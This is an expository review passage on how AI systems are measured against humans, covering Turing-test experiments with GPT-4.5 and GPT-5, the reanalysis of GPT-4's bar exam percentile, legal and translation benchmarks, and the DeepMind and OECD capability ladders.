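Jones and Bergen deny that such tricks fully explain the result. To win half its games, they argue, a program has to seem more human than half of the people it meets, and surface features alone could not achieve that. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if judges decide mainly on style, a program with the right style can beat a person who has given style no thought. But style would not have been enough without ability. A program that typed in lower case and made mistakes would still have to follow the conversation, get the jokes and answer questions about its day without contradicting itself. ELIZA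 could not do this, and the models in the trial run differed in how well they did it.

For these reasons Jones and Bergen interpret the game as a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. They suggest that in 1950 a machine would have been recognized mainly by its lack of intelligence, so a test of humanlikeness looked like a test of intelligence. GPT-4.5's result shows that, with suitable instructions, it can pass for a person in a short text conversation with a stranger. This ability matters for fraud, political persuasion and jobs that consist of brief exchanges with customers, and a mathematics exam would not have revealed it.

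### Harder versions

Five minutes is a short time to tell an AI from a person, particularly while managing two conversations. For the journal version, Jones and Bergen ran 396 games with 205 people from Prolific, raised the limit to 15 minutes and did not let judges stop early. The typical conversation grew from eight messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona.

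GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMA 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again, although GPT-5's lead over its human rivals was barely significant. GPT-5 also scored well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 had reached with people from the same website. The longer conversations may have helped the judges, or GPT-5 may have been worse at imitating a person. The study can't show which, because neither GPT model was tested at both lengths.

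Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in New Zealand, reported in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. They followed Turing's original instructions as closely as they could and set no time limit. They also ran the game in which a man pretends to be a woman, which gave them a figure for the baseline that Turing had not quantified. Judges identified the man correctly in 16 of 37 games, or 43%. They identified GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4.5, in 36 of 37.

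Temtsin and his co-authors attribute earlier passes in large part to the five-minute limit. Their judges took 14 minutes on average to expose the machine, and only four of the 74 games ended within five. Yet the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, which counts against their explanation, as does the 15-minute study. The model and its prompt seem to explain the different result better. GPT-4-Turbo was told to write formally, in no more than two sentences, and to make frequent grammatical errors, a combination few students would use in a chat. A newer model with a better persona might have done much better under the same conditions, but no one has yet repeated the experiment with one.

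When the man played, the judges' accuracy was 43%, which was not significantly different from chance, so 50% seems to be a reasonable substitute for Turing's own baseline. Researchers who use it would not need to run the second game.

Tests with one contestant at a time are less demanding and can produce a misleading pass. Temtsin and colleagues report that in one such test, which Jones and Bergen ran in 2024, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and actual humans for human 67% of the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the 50% standard despite scoring 13 points below people. This cannot happen when a judge must choose between a person and a program, because the score then compares the two directly. GPT-4's persona in the 2024 test was again a young person who used slang and made spelling mistakes, and Temtsin and colleagues point out its resemblance to Eugene Goostman, the supposed 13-year-old.

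People and machines can also be compared on tasks other than conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, including captioning images, associating words and estimating colours. They compared 37 AI systems with 636 people and used 1,916 human judges. They found a narrowing gap, which is a more modest result than a pass, and the wider range of tasks makes it harder for a system to succeed through a single well-chosen persona.

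GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so even the long games don't include models from 2026. The imitation games of April 2026 had no human judges.

Experts may also do better than undergraduates. In the surveys after the games, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy, but this doesn't show how well people who study these systems for a living would do. The experiment also couldn't have identified a few exceptional judges, because each person judged at most four games, and someone who guessed would get all four right one time in sixteen. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback. Practice could make a large difference, since judges in these games never learned whether they had been right.

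Some people would accept only a much harder test. One objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *large language models pass the turing test*, was that nobody should say AI has passed until it has met further conditions. The best-known conditions come from a 2002 bet, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil wagered $10,000 against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the program and three people, for two hours apiece. To pass, the program must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it, on the whole, as at least as human as two of the three people.

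Two hours with one contestant gives a judge far more evidence than half of a five-minute game. A persona that answers in a word or two would be hard to sustain for that long, and a judge could return to an earlier answer and check it. But the bet uses only three judges. If the ranking is ignored, a program with a 30% chance of fooling each of them would still fool two or more about one time in five. The bet is therefore a more demanding test of conversation than Jones and Bergen's experiment, but a less precise measurement.

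### Does a pass show human-level intelligence?

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, David Danks and Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who worked on the experiment), all of UC San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Their argument starts from Turing and treats success in his game as part of the evidence.

The four authors take general intelligence to mean enough breadth and depth of ability, and they use clear cases such as ordinary people to set what counts as "enough". It doesn't require perfection, or skill beyond that of any human. Erika Johnson's account for the University of California describes three tiers of evidence. The first, which the authors call the Turing-test level, consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent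 creative and practical reasoning. The third, which few people reach, includes revolutionary scientific discoveries. The authors think the leading language models have already met the first two.

A tiered argument like this avoids some of the problems with Turing's game because it doesn't rely on one test to settle everything. Jones and Bergen likewise say that no single test of intelligence could be decisive. The critics mostly object to inferring intelligence from performance.

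In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their short reply in *Nature*. They argue that good results on known tasks do not show the flexibility and reliability that "artificial general intelligence" originally meant. Two systems can also give the same answers for different reasons. In one of their studies, people and language models often agreed on how reliable a news source was, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts.

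This example is useful because it turns a dispute about inner processes into a difference that a test can detect. Their case against the Turing test is less up to date. They cite Eugene Goostman to show that programs can pass by exploiting gullible judges, but Goostman fooled only a third of its judges, while GPT-4.5 was taken for the human more often than real people were, by judges who usually recognized ELIZA as a program. Some of their evidence that AI can do only a small part of most jobs also dates from 2023, before the models in dispute existed. Their point about reliability is stronger, since a five-minute chat gives a system few chances to fail.

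In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Alfredo Vannacci, who also wrote to *Nature*, objects to the comparison itself. Chen and his co-authors treat a person and a language model as two closed boxes to be compared by their outputs. Vannacci calls this symmetry fictitious because human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which we get the concept, while a language model is something people designed to predict text. Like Searle's Chinese room, his objection concerns what we can infer about a mind from a pass, not whether the system can do the task.

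Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that engineers build language models to produce the signs of intelligence, so using those same signs to evaluate them is circular. The 73% result partly supports him, since the researchers chose the persona for its success at the same game they then used to test the model. But GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without the persona, so its training alone was not enough to make it pass for human.

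There is also disagreement about what the question means. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, complains that the *Nature* piece slides from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", then decides that the bigger problem is the question the piece set out to answer. As a question about measurement, it does change partway through. The first tier compares a system with almost anyone who can hold a conversation, and the second compares it with olympiad medallists and people with doctorates, a tiny share of the population. A system could do well against the medallists and still fail at something that nearly every adult can do. Calling both tiers "human-level" hides which people the system has matched, and at what.

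## GPT-4's bar exam percentile and the choice of comparison group

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4, then its newest language model, had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which most American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the score as 298 out of 400 and placed it in the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile. Forbes reported in a headline that GPT-4 beat 90% of "lawyers trying to pass the bar", though people taking the exam to qualify are not yet lawyers.

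*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) kept GPT-4's score of 298 on the Uniform Bar Exam but ranked it against different test-takers. Half the exam's marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and other written tasks. GPT-4 had scored 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
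|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

### Why the rank moved

The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI's report cites no source for GPT-4's. Martínez traced the figure to a footnote in a draft paper by Daniel Katz and colleagues, who had run the simulated exam for OpenAI. They had used a chart "from a recent exam administration". Until 2019 Illinois published such charts for its own, similar exam, and its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

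Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Repeaters score lower, so the median score in the Illinois charts was equivalent to 264 points in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score of 298 therefore falls at a much higher percentile among February candidates than among July candidates.

July takers include some repeaters too, about 23% nationally, and these average 16 points less than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. No chart exists for first-timers alone, so Martínez estimated one. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, twice the published average for the multiple-choice half. He then worked out the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, from a pass mark and the share of people who fail:

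standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) / z

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the pass mark, calculated from the failure rate. His table implies a standard deviation of about 35 points, which puts GPT-4 about 0.3 standard deviations above the first-time average, at the 62nd percentile.

Removing people whom a system outscored lowers its percentile, so GPT-4 ranks lower among first-timers who passed than among all first-timers. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270, and about 31% of first-timers score below it. GPT-4 outscored 62% of first-timers, made up of the 31% who failed and another 31% who passed. Since 69% passed in total, GPT-4 outscored 31/69, or 45%, of those who passed. Martínez's table also gives the 45th percentile, though his abstract gives the 48th.

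The essay figure for people who passed is less certain because Martínez calculated it by removing everyone with an essay score below 135, half the usual pass mark. Some people pass with weaker essays because their multiple-choice scores are strong. GPT-4 would have outscored some of them on the essays, so its true essay rank among those who passed is probably a little above the 15th percentile.

Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as favouring a comparison with first-time takers, or with people who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. Comparing it with people who passed fits most of the conclusions people drew from the result. But those people were just entering the profession when they took the exam, and they had little reason to aim for a score above 270. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI rate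 whole systems by percentile, so they involve the same choice of comparison group.

A percentile also depends on how finely the exam separates its candidates. GPT-4 got the top mark, 5 out of 5, on a high-school biology exam, but OpenAI reported this as the 85th percentile because 15% of candidates get that mark.

### How firm the score was

Martínez also checked GPT-4's score of 298. He ran the multiple-choice half 50 times, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, almost the same as the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had found. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given worked examples and a tailored prompt. These results rank at the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed. On this half of the exam, changing the prompt could move GPT-4's rank more than changing the comparison group from July test takers to people who passed, which lowered it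 from the 86th percentile to the 69th.

The essay score is harder to trust. Official graders have a detailed marking guide for each question, train together and mark without knowing whose work they are reading. Katz and colleagues marked GPT-4's essays themselves by comparing them with good answers published by the state of Maryland. Only the examining board knows what scores those answers received. Katz and colleagues did later send blinded samples to independent lawyers, who gave marks at least as high.

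Experts disagree widely when they grade legal essays. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes 15 scripts from a German practice exam, each marked by 15 or 16 graders who had a model solution but no points scheme. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. An error of nine points out of 200 in GPT-4's essay score would hardly be surprising. Martínez calculates that a score nine points lower would put its essays at the 31st percentile of July takers and below the 5th among people who passed.

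The original researchers reject his recalculation, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Their main claim, that GPT-4 passed, holds unless the essay marks were far too high, because its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark. That claim is also criterion-referenced, so changing the comparison group, as the table does, doesn't affect it.

### Legal exams and legal work since GPT-4

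GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and newer models do better on the multiple-choice half of the exam. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 practice questions. They therefore got 88.5% to 93.5% right, compared with about 76% for GPT-4 on similar questions. This is weak evidence for the exact figures, because Descrybe was advertising a rival product that it said missed none, and the practice questions may have been in the models' training data.

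Written answers remain harder for AI than objective questions. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a comparison on Indian legal exams, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average top human score on all four objective exams. It also found that graders mostly preferred the human's work on written exams. On the practice and procedure exam, all five graders gave Gemini a lower mark than the person, by between half a point and 30 points.

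A Thai experiment dealt with several weaknesses of the GPT-4 test. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), qualified examiners wrote three new questions that no model could have seen. Eight language models and 42 people preparing for the bar answered them. The researchers copied the models' answers into ordinary exam booklets, and the examiners did not know that any candidate was a machine.

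The eight models averaged 13.12 out of 30 and the people 12.04. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 20, one point less than the best person, while the weakest model scored 8. The choice of models therefore also affects how AI compares with people, since all eight together were about average and the best two were close to the top.

The pass rates were also nearly equal. Of the 42 people, 15 (36%) reached the usual pass mark of 15. Akarajaradwong and colleagues write that two of the eight models (25%) passed, which they say one could read as underperformance. But their table of scores shows that three passed (38%). With only eight, one more pass moves the models' pass rate from below the people's to above it.

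Results also varied by question, which the averages don't show. The models scored lower than people on a question about who is liable for a partnership's debts, with a mean of 3.00 against 3.86, but higher on the other two. One examiner gave 1 out of 10 to an answer that reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law, while two others gave it 7 and 8, a difference that could decide whether a candidate passes.

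Exams are only a step towards legal work. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the testing company Vals AI collected 413 research questions written by experts and gave models search tools. An answer counted only if it was fully correct, since one missing case or outdated citation can make legal advice unusable. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 13 models in the paper, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) puts the rate on this benchmark at 48% in July 2026 and 55% in October. On another benchmark, LegalReasonBench, no model had met every criterion on any matter.

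AI can be rated more favourably when judges compare its answers with people's than when they check whether its work is fully correct. Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* describes a blind study in which law professors preferred AI answers to those of other law professors. This is consistent with the lower rates of fully correct work, because an answer can be better than another professor's and still contain an error.

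### Human parity in translation

The verdict on GPT-4's bar exam performance depended on the comparison group. In a dispute over machine translation, the verdict depended on what the judges read and what they had to decide, even though the people being compared stayed the same.

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's system had reached "human parity" with professional translators, meaning that its average rating did not differ significantly from that of the human translations on one set of news stories. Bilingual crowd workers rated one sentence at a time on a sliding scale. GPT-4.5 later passed the Turing test under the same kind of rule, which is easier to satisfy when the test is coarse.

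Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators with at least three years' experience judge the same translations. The translators saw the human and machine versions side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. Some compared how well each version conveyed the Chinese original, and others judged only which was better English. Both groups judged single sentences and whole articles.

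| What the judges compared | Preferred the human version, ties excluded | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 of 189 (46%) | No |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 of 178 (58%) | Yes |
| English style, single sentences | 106 of 172 (62%) | Yes |
| English style, whole articles | 99 of 143 (69%) | Yes |

When professional judges compared single sentences for meaning, they chose the machine translation slightly more often, so using professionals was not enough to overturn Microsoft's result. They clearly preferred the human translation for meaning only when they read whole articles. For style, they preferred the human version even sentence by sentence. Läubli and colleagues changed the judges, the rating method and the questions all at once, so it is unclear from the style result how much was due to the judges' expertise.

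One article was about an app whose name the human translator always gave as "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translated it as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. Someone who sees only one of those sentences cannot notice the inconsistency. The system translated each sentence separately, so testing it on separate sentences left out the part of the job it could not do.

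The reanalysis used only four judges for meaning and four for style, and they often disagreed with one another. Today's language models can also read a whole article before translating it, so the gap that Läubli and colleagues found may have narrowed or closed. The dispute is still a useful example because the translations stayed the same, and whether the machine had reached "human parity" depended on the size of the passage shown to the judge.

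### Faults in other human baselines

These two cases are not unusual. In 2025 Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines used in AI evaluations, and Romero and colleagues cite their review for the problems of small or convenience samples, mismatched test items and unreported uncertainty.

The GPT-4 percentile had a version of each fault. Its comparison sample was large, since hundreds of people sit a single state's exam, but it was a convenience sample, used because Illinois had put a chart online. The people's exams were officially graded and the model's was not. OpenAI also described its percentiles as conservative, meaning the lower end of the possible range, but Martínez's estimates for most groups are more than 20 points lower. An adequate margin of error needed to cover the choice of group as well as chance.

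Developers can avoid many of these faults by following a checklist. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers evaluations of chemical and biological risk, requires developers to describe the people tested and to justify comparing the model with any human statistic other than the mean or the one they use for the model. This guards against comparing a model's best attempt with an average person's only attempt without comment. Developers without a human baseline must explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, what they used instead, such as expert judgement, and how they obtained it.

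Reports have not met this standard consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against the checklist. All three included some of the recommended details, but unevenly, and a few appeared in none of the reports. Such a checklist can show readers which comparison group was used, but not which group is right for a given claim. Romero and colleagues try to avoid local samples altogether by estimating how the world's population would score.

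### Why an exam score may not carry over

Even if a developer did everything on the checklist and a model scored exactly as well as the median newly qualified lawyer, the score could mean something different for the model. Nagl follows a standard approach in educational measurement, which treats a score as valid for a particular use when evidence supports every inference from the answers to the decision based on the score. A licensing board infers from the answers that a candidate knows some law, from that knowledge that the candidate can handle law the exam did not cover, and from that ability that the candidate can be trusted with clients.

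Inferring how well a person will do legal work from their bar exam score relies on a pattern of abilities that examiners know well. The exam samples a small part of a lawyer's work, but someone who can answer its questions has usually spent years reading cases and writing arguments. That person can probably also follow a client's instructions, remember last week's meeting and notice when two documents conflict. The exam tests little of this directly, which is fine as long as these abilities tend to accompany a good score. A machine may have acquired the skill that the exam tests without the others, in which case its score predicts much less about how well it would do legal work.

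GPT-4's results on other exams suggest that its abilities did not go together as they do in people. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the percentile OpenAI reported rose by 80 points on the bar exam and 40 points on the law school admission test, but did not change on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school. Martínez notes that GPT-4 ranked between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a high-school exam in English literature. These ranks come from different groups of people, so they cannot be compared exactly. Still, half of the bar exam is writing, and few people who did very well on the exam would do so poorly on other writing exams.

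The bar exam is an imperfect guide to legal ability, even for people. Martínez points out that it tests general legal principles instead of the law of any one state, and that practising lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions. For people, a law degree and supervised early work can make up for some of what the exam misses. A model has neither, so anyone who relies on its score has to test separately for the abilities the exam doesn't cover.

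A model that has seen an exam question and its answer in training may repeat the answer without knowing the law well enough to solve a new problem of the same kind. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam problems in training. For each exam, it also calculated a score without those problems and reported the lower of the two scores. This is a sensible precaution, but a search for copies can miss a question that someone has reworded or discussed online. *Caveat Lector* (2024) objects that outsiders could not judge the significance of the bar result because OpenAI had disclosed so little about the training data.

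A model can train on nearly everything ever published about an exam, which Martínez compares to taking a closed-book exam with the book open. Students also practise on old papers, and this is not considered cheating, but a student may work through only a few hundred questions and forget many of them. New questions, such as those in the Thai experiment, prevent a model from repeating known answers, though it will still have trained on far more legal text than any candidate has read.

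### When the comparison answers a practical question

An employer may only need to know whether a machine can take over a particular task from the people who do it now, not whether it has a lawyer's abilities. Romero and colleagues defend human baselines for this use. The developer can test the task itself, so it matters much less whether a score predicts other skills. Memorised knowledge is also no objection if it helps with the employer's real cases.

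For such a study, the test should use tasks sampled from the real work, and the baseline should come from the people the machine would replace, using their usual tools. Vals AI's *VLAIR* came close to this in a 2025 study of legal research. It gave lawyers and four AI products, including ChatGPT, 200 questions of the kinds common in private practice. LawNext (2025) reported that all four products scored above the lawyers and within four points of one another.

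The results for each type of question are more useful to a law firm than the overall score. AI did better than lawyers at finding a case or statute from its common name, according to Mondaq, but lawyers did much better on surveys of the law in all 50 states. The AI products also scored 14 points lower on questions involving several jurisdictions than on those involving one. On this evidence, a firm could have given AI the simple look-ups and kept the surveys for its lawyers, although the products tested are now a year old.

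Replacing a lawyer is a larger step than helping with individual tasks, because somebody still has to choose the tasks, check the answers and take responsibility for the advice. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, AI can cut internal costs for companies that buy legal services by helping with individual tasks, but to do without an outside law firm, these companies would also need reliable execution, verification and professional judgement.

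## Google DeepMind's and the OECD's ladders of levels

The bar exam percentiles ranked GPT-4 on a single exam. "Position: Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed a similar ranking for whole systems across every kind of mental work. The machine-learning conference ICML published the paper in 2024.

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier ideas of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them.

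1. Judge a system by what it can do and ignore how it does it. AGI therefore needs neither consciousness nor human-like thinking.
2. Measure both performance, meaning how well a system does a task, and generality, meaning how many kinds of task it can do.
3. Require mental tasks but no physical ones. Include "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
4. Judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
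5. Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even when these are hard to score.
6. Describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line, as the car industry does with its levels of driving automation.

The result is a grid with performance down the side and generality across the top. These are some of the systems the paper placed in it in 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
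|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online crowd work done by people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
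| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None yet |

The two chess programs fit their levels, since nobody can now beat Stockfish, while Deep Blue beat Kasparov in only one match, which didn't prove its rank. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold at level 5 because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks better than the world's top scientists. The calculator's level is harder to explain, because it outperforms everyone at arithmetic and so belongs at level 5 by performance alone. Morris and colleagues put it at level 0 because it isn't AI, but that is a judgement about how it works, which the first principle was meant to exclude.

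The grid helps sort out arguments about whether AGI has arrived, because people who disagree about that may mean different levels by "AGI" and still agree about what the machines can do. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that the leading language models already were AGI, and Morris and colleagues equate that definition of AGI with level 1. A machine that can do the mental tasks people typically do would be at level 2. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which corresponds to level 4.

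### How many tasks are "most tasks"?

A general system must meet a level's standard on most mental tasks to be rated at that level. In 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at writing short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore rated them Emerging overall.

The paper has no list of tasks, so "most" has no fixed meaning. Suppose a system outscores 95% of skilled adults at coding and 60% of them at two other tasks, but does no better than an unskilled person at four more. If "most" means more than half, the system's level depends on how finely the testers divide up coding.

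| Coding counts as | Tasks at the 50th percentile or above | Tasks at the 90th percentile or above | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 3 of 7 (43%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | Emerging |
| Four tasks | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | Competent |
| Seven tasks | 9 of 13 (69%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | Expert |

If the system had to meet the standard on 90% of tasks, it would be Emerging in all three cases. Morris and colleagues decline to set a percentage, but they expect it to be very high and below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat passing "the majority" of a future benchmark as enough. The same system could be rated two levels higher if the threshold were a bare majority rather than a very high percentage.

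Morris and colleagues' main answer to the missing list of tasks is a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks under an agreed procedure. No fixed list could cover everything a general system might do, and new tasks would also show whether a system can handle problems its developers did not prepare it for. They argue that if a system keeps passing most of the new tasks, any remaining failures are probably too unusual to matter in practice. This is a sensible way to test generality, but it makes levels harder to compare over time. A system could drop a level because testers added tasks it can't do, so testers would need to give the benchmark version with each rating. Morris and colleagues leave others to build the benchmark, and their own ratings of AI systems are approximate.

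### Who are the skilled adults?

From level 2 upwards, AI is compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues include everyone who is literate and fluent, which is a much lower standard than comparing it with professional writers. They don't specify who counts as skilled at other tasks. The choice of group can change the rating, since GPT-4's bar exam score would make it Expert among February candidates, Competent among all first-time candidates and below Competent among those who passed.

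Morris and colleagues do not always keep to their own comparison group. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But Expert requires reaching the 90th percentile of adults with the skill, and if these are people who draw well, being better than most people falls far short of that. It is hard to say who the skilled adults would be for Siri and Alexa, since no person does the job of a smart speaker.

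The comparison group also changes between levels 1 and 2, from unskilled people to skilled ones. A system at the 30th percentile of skilled adults might be far better than an unskilled person, but Emerging is the highest level whose standard it fully meets.

Testers must also decide what help people in the comparison group may use. Morris and colleagues leave this open but suggest that it depends on what people would realistically use instead of the AI. A self-driving car, for example, should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is how people would otherwise travel.

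### Unequal steps and uneven systems

The steps between levels are not equal amounts of skill. If skill follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the median, and the 99th is about one standard deviation above that. The distance to level 5 depends on how many people have the skill. The best of a thousand people would typically be a little over three standard deviations above the median, and the best of a million nearly five. Like any percentile scale, the ladder can't be used to rank systems that already outperform everyone.

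Morris and colleagues don't claim that the steps between levels are equal. They expect uneven progress and think that a system able to learn new skills might advance much faster. Because a general system's level depends on most of its tasks, improvement where it is already strong may not change its level. The invented system above could go from the 95th to the 99th percentile at coding and stay at the same level.

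If one of that system's four weak tasks is learning new skills, counting tasks may be the wrong method. Morris and colleagues call learning essential to generality, because no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. On that view, a system that codes like an expert but barely learns shouldn't count as a Competent general system, however many coding tasks the benchmark contains. But they leave open whether any task should be compulsory, and without such a rule, a system's strength in coding can make up for its weakness in learning.

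They suggest that developers publish a system's level for each skill alongside its overall rating. A buyer could then see "Expert at coding, Emerging at learning" and judge whether the weakness matters for the job. This works better than adjusting the word "most" in any way, but it makes the overall level much less important.

A rating can also differ between the laboratory and everyday use. Morris and colleagues thought DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice because most users did not know how to write good prompts. Their fourth principle supports the higher laboratory rating, but their fifth, which concerns realistic tasks, supports the lower one.

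### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They rate AI on nine scales, each with five levels described in words. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving information as Google Search does. Level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

On the Manipulation scale, for example, a level 2 robot can handle objects of various shapes in a controlled setting with little clutter. A level 3 robot can cope with moderate clutter, changing surroundings and objects that vary in size and weight. A factory manager can compare these descriptions with the work on a production line without knowing how many people could do the same work.

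A group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales with the OECD over five years, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the experts used formal tests, competitions and studies of individual systems where these existed, and their own judgement elsewhere. Few tests exist for social interaction and creativity, whereas researchers have been testing language and vision for decades.

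The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the ratings as of November 2024 and the reasons for them. The table includes the levels for language models where the OECD gave any.

| Scale | Best AI | Language models | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | Sound analytical reasoning, factual reliability |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | A body, a sense of identity, good social perception |
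| Problem solving | 2 | 1 | Robustness |
| Creativity | 3 | 2 | Work that departs clearly from existing human work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | Evaluating one's own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | Learning step by step from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Not given | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Not given | Coping with clutter and change |
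| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Not given | Reliable multi-step work with people |

The level 1 for problem solving comes from the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a post by the team behind the indicators. Older symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules, scored higher because they were more dependable in narrow fields such as planning deliveries. AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, got the 3 for creativity because its strategies were surprising. The "Best AI" column therefore combines scores from several kinds of machine, and no single system had all of these abilities.

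### Problems with the described levels

Levels described in words still need a rule for how much of the description a system must meet. OECD experts gave a system a level if it reliably showed most aspects of the description. Under this rule, language models were rated level 3 for language, although they invented facts, reasoned poorly and could not learn as they went. But the account of the method says that AI at a given level can reproduce *all* aspects of the ability up to that level. Under that stricter rule, language models would probably have been rated level 2.

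The levels are also ordered as if systems master easier things before harder ones, but language models did not develop this way. They could do some of what level 3 of the problem-solving scale requires, such as solving problems described in ordinary language, but they made too many errors for the experts to trust them at lower levels. A single problem-solving number hides this unevenness, much as an overall AGI level does.

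Levels with the same number on different scales also differ in how hard they are to reach. The experts expected AI to stop inventing facts at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but put critical evaluation of knowledge, a closely related ability, at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges that later versions may need to resolve such differences.

Current AI sits at levels 2 and 3 partly because the experts who built the scales put what AI had already achieved near the bottom and what remained near the top. A 3 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean that AI is 60% of the way to human ability. Some scales also compare AI with average people, while others use experts. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* gives the example of a teacher who needs level 5 in language and social interaction to adapt lessons to different pupils. That is ordinary professional work,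 so level 5 doesn't always mean exceptional talent.

The ratings are nearly two years old and leave out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. The OECD said it would rate these models in the next edition and planned an update for early 2026, but in June 2026 the page for its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project still listed no new ratings. A separate technical report describes the method in more detail and includes a draft tenth scale, for consciousness, that the OECD left out of the published set.

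*The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in 2026, puts the OECD's scales to a new use by comparing the level AI has reached on each scale with the level an occupation requires. A small gap means AI is close to what the job needs. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative jobs have the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales.

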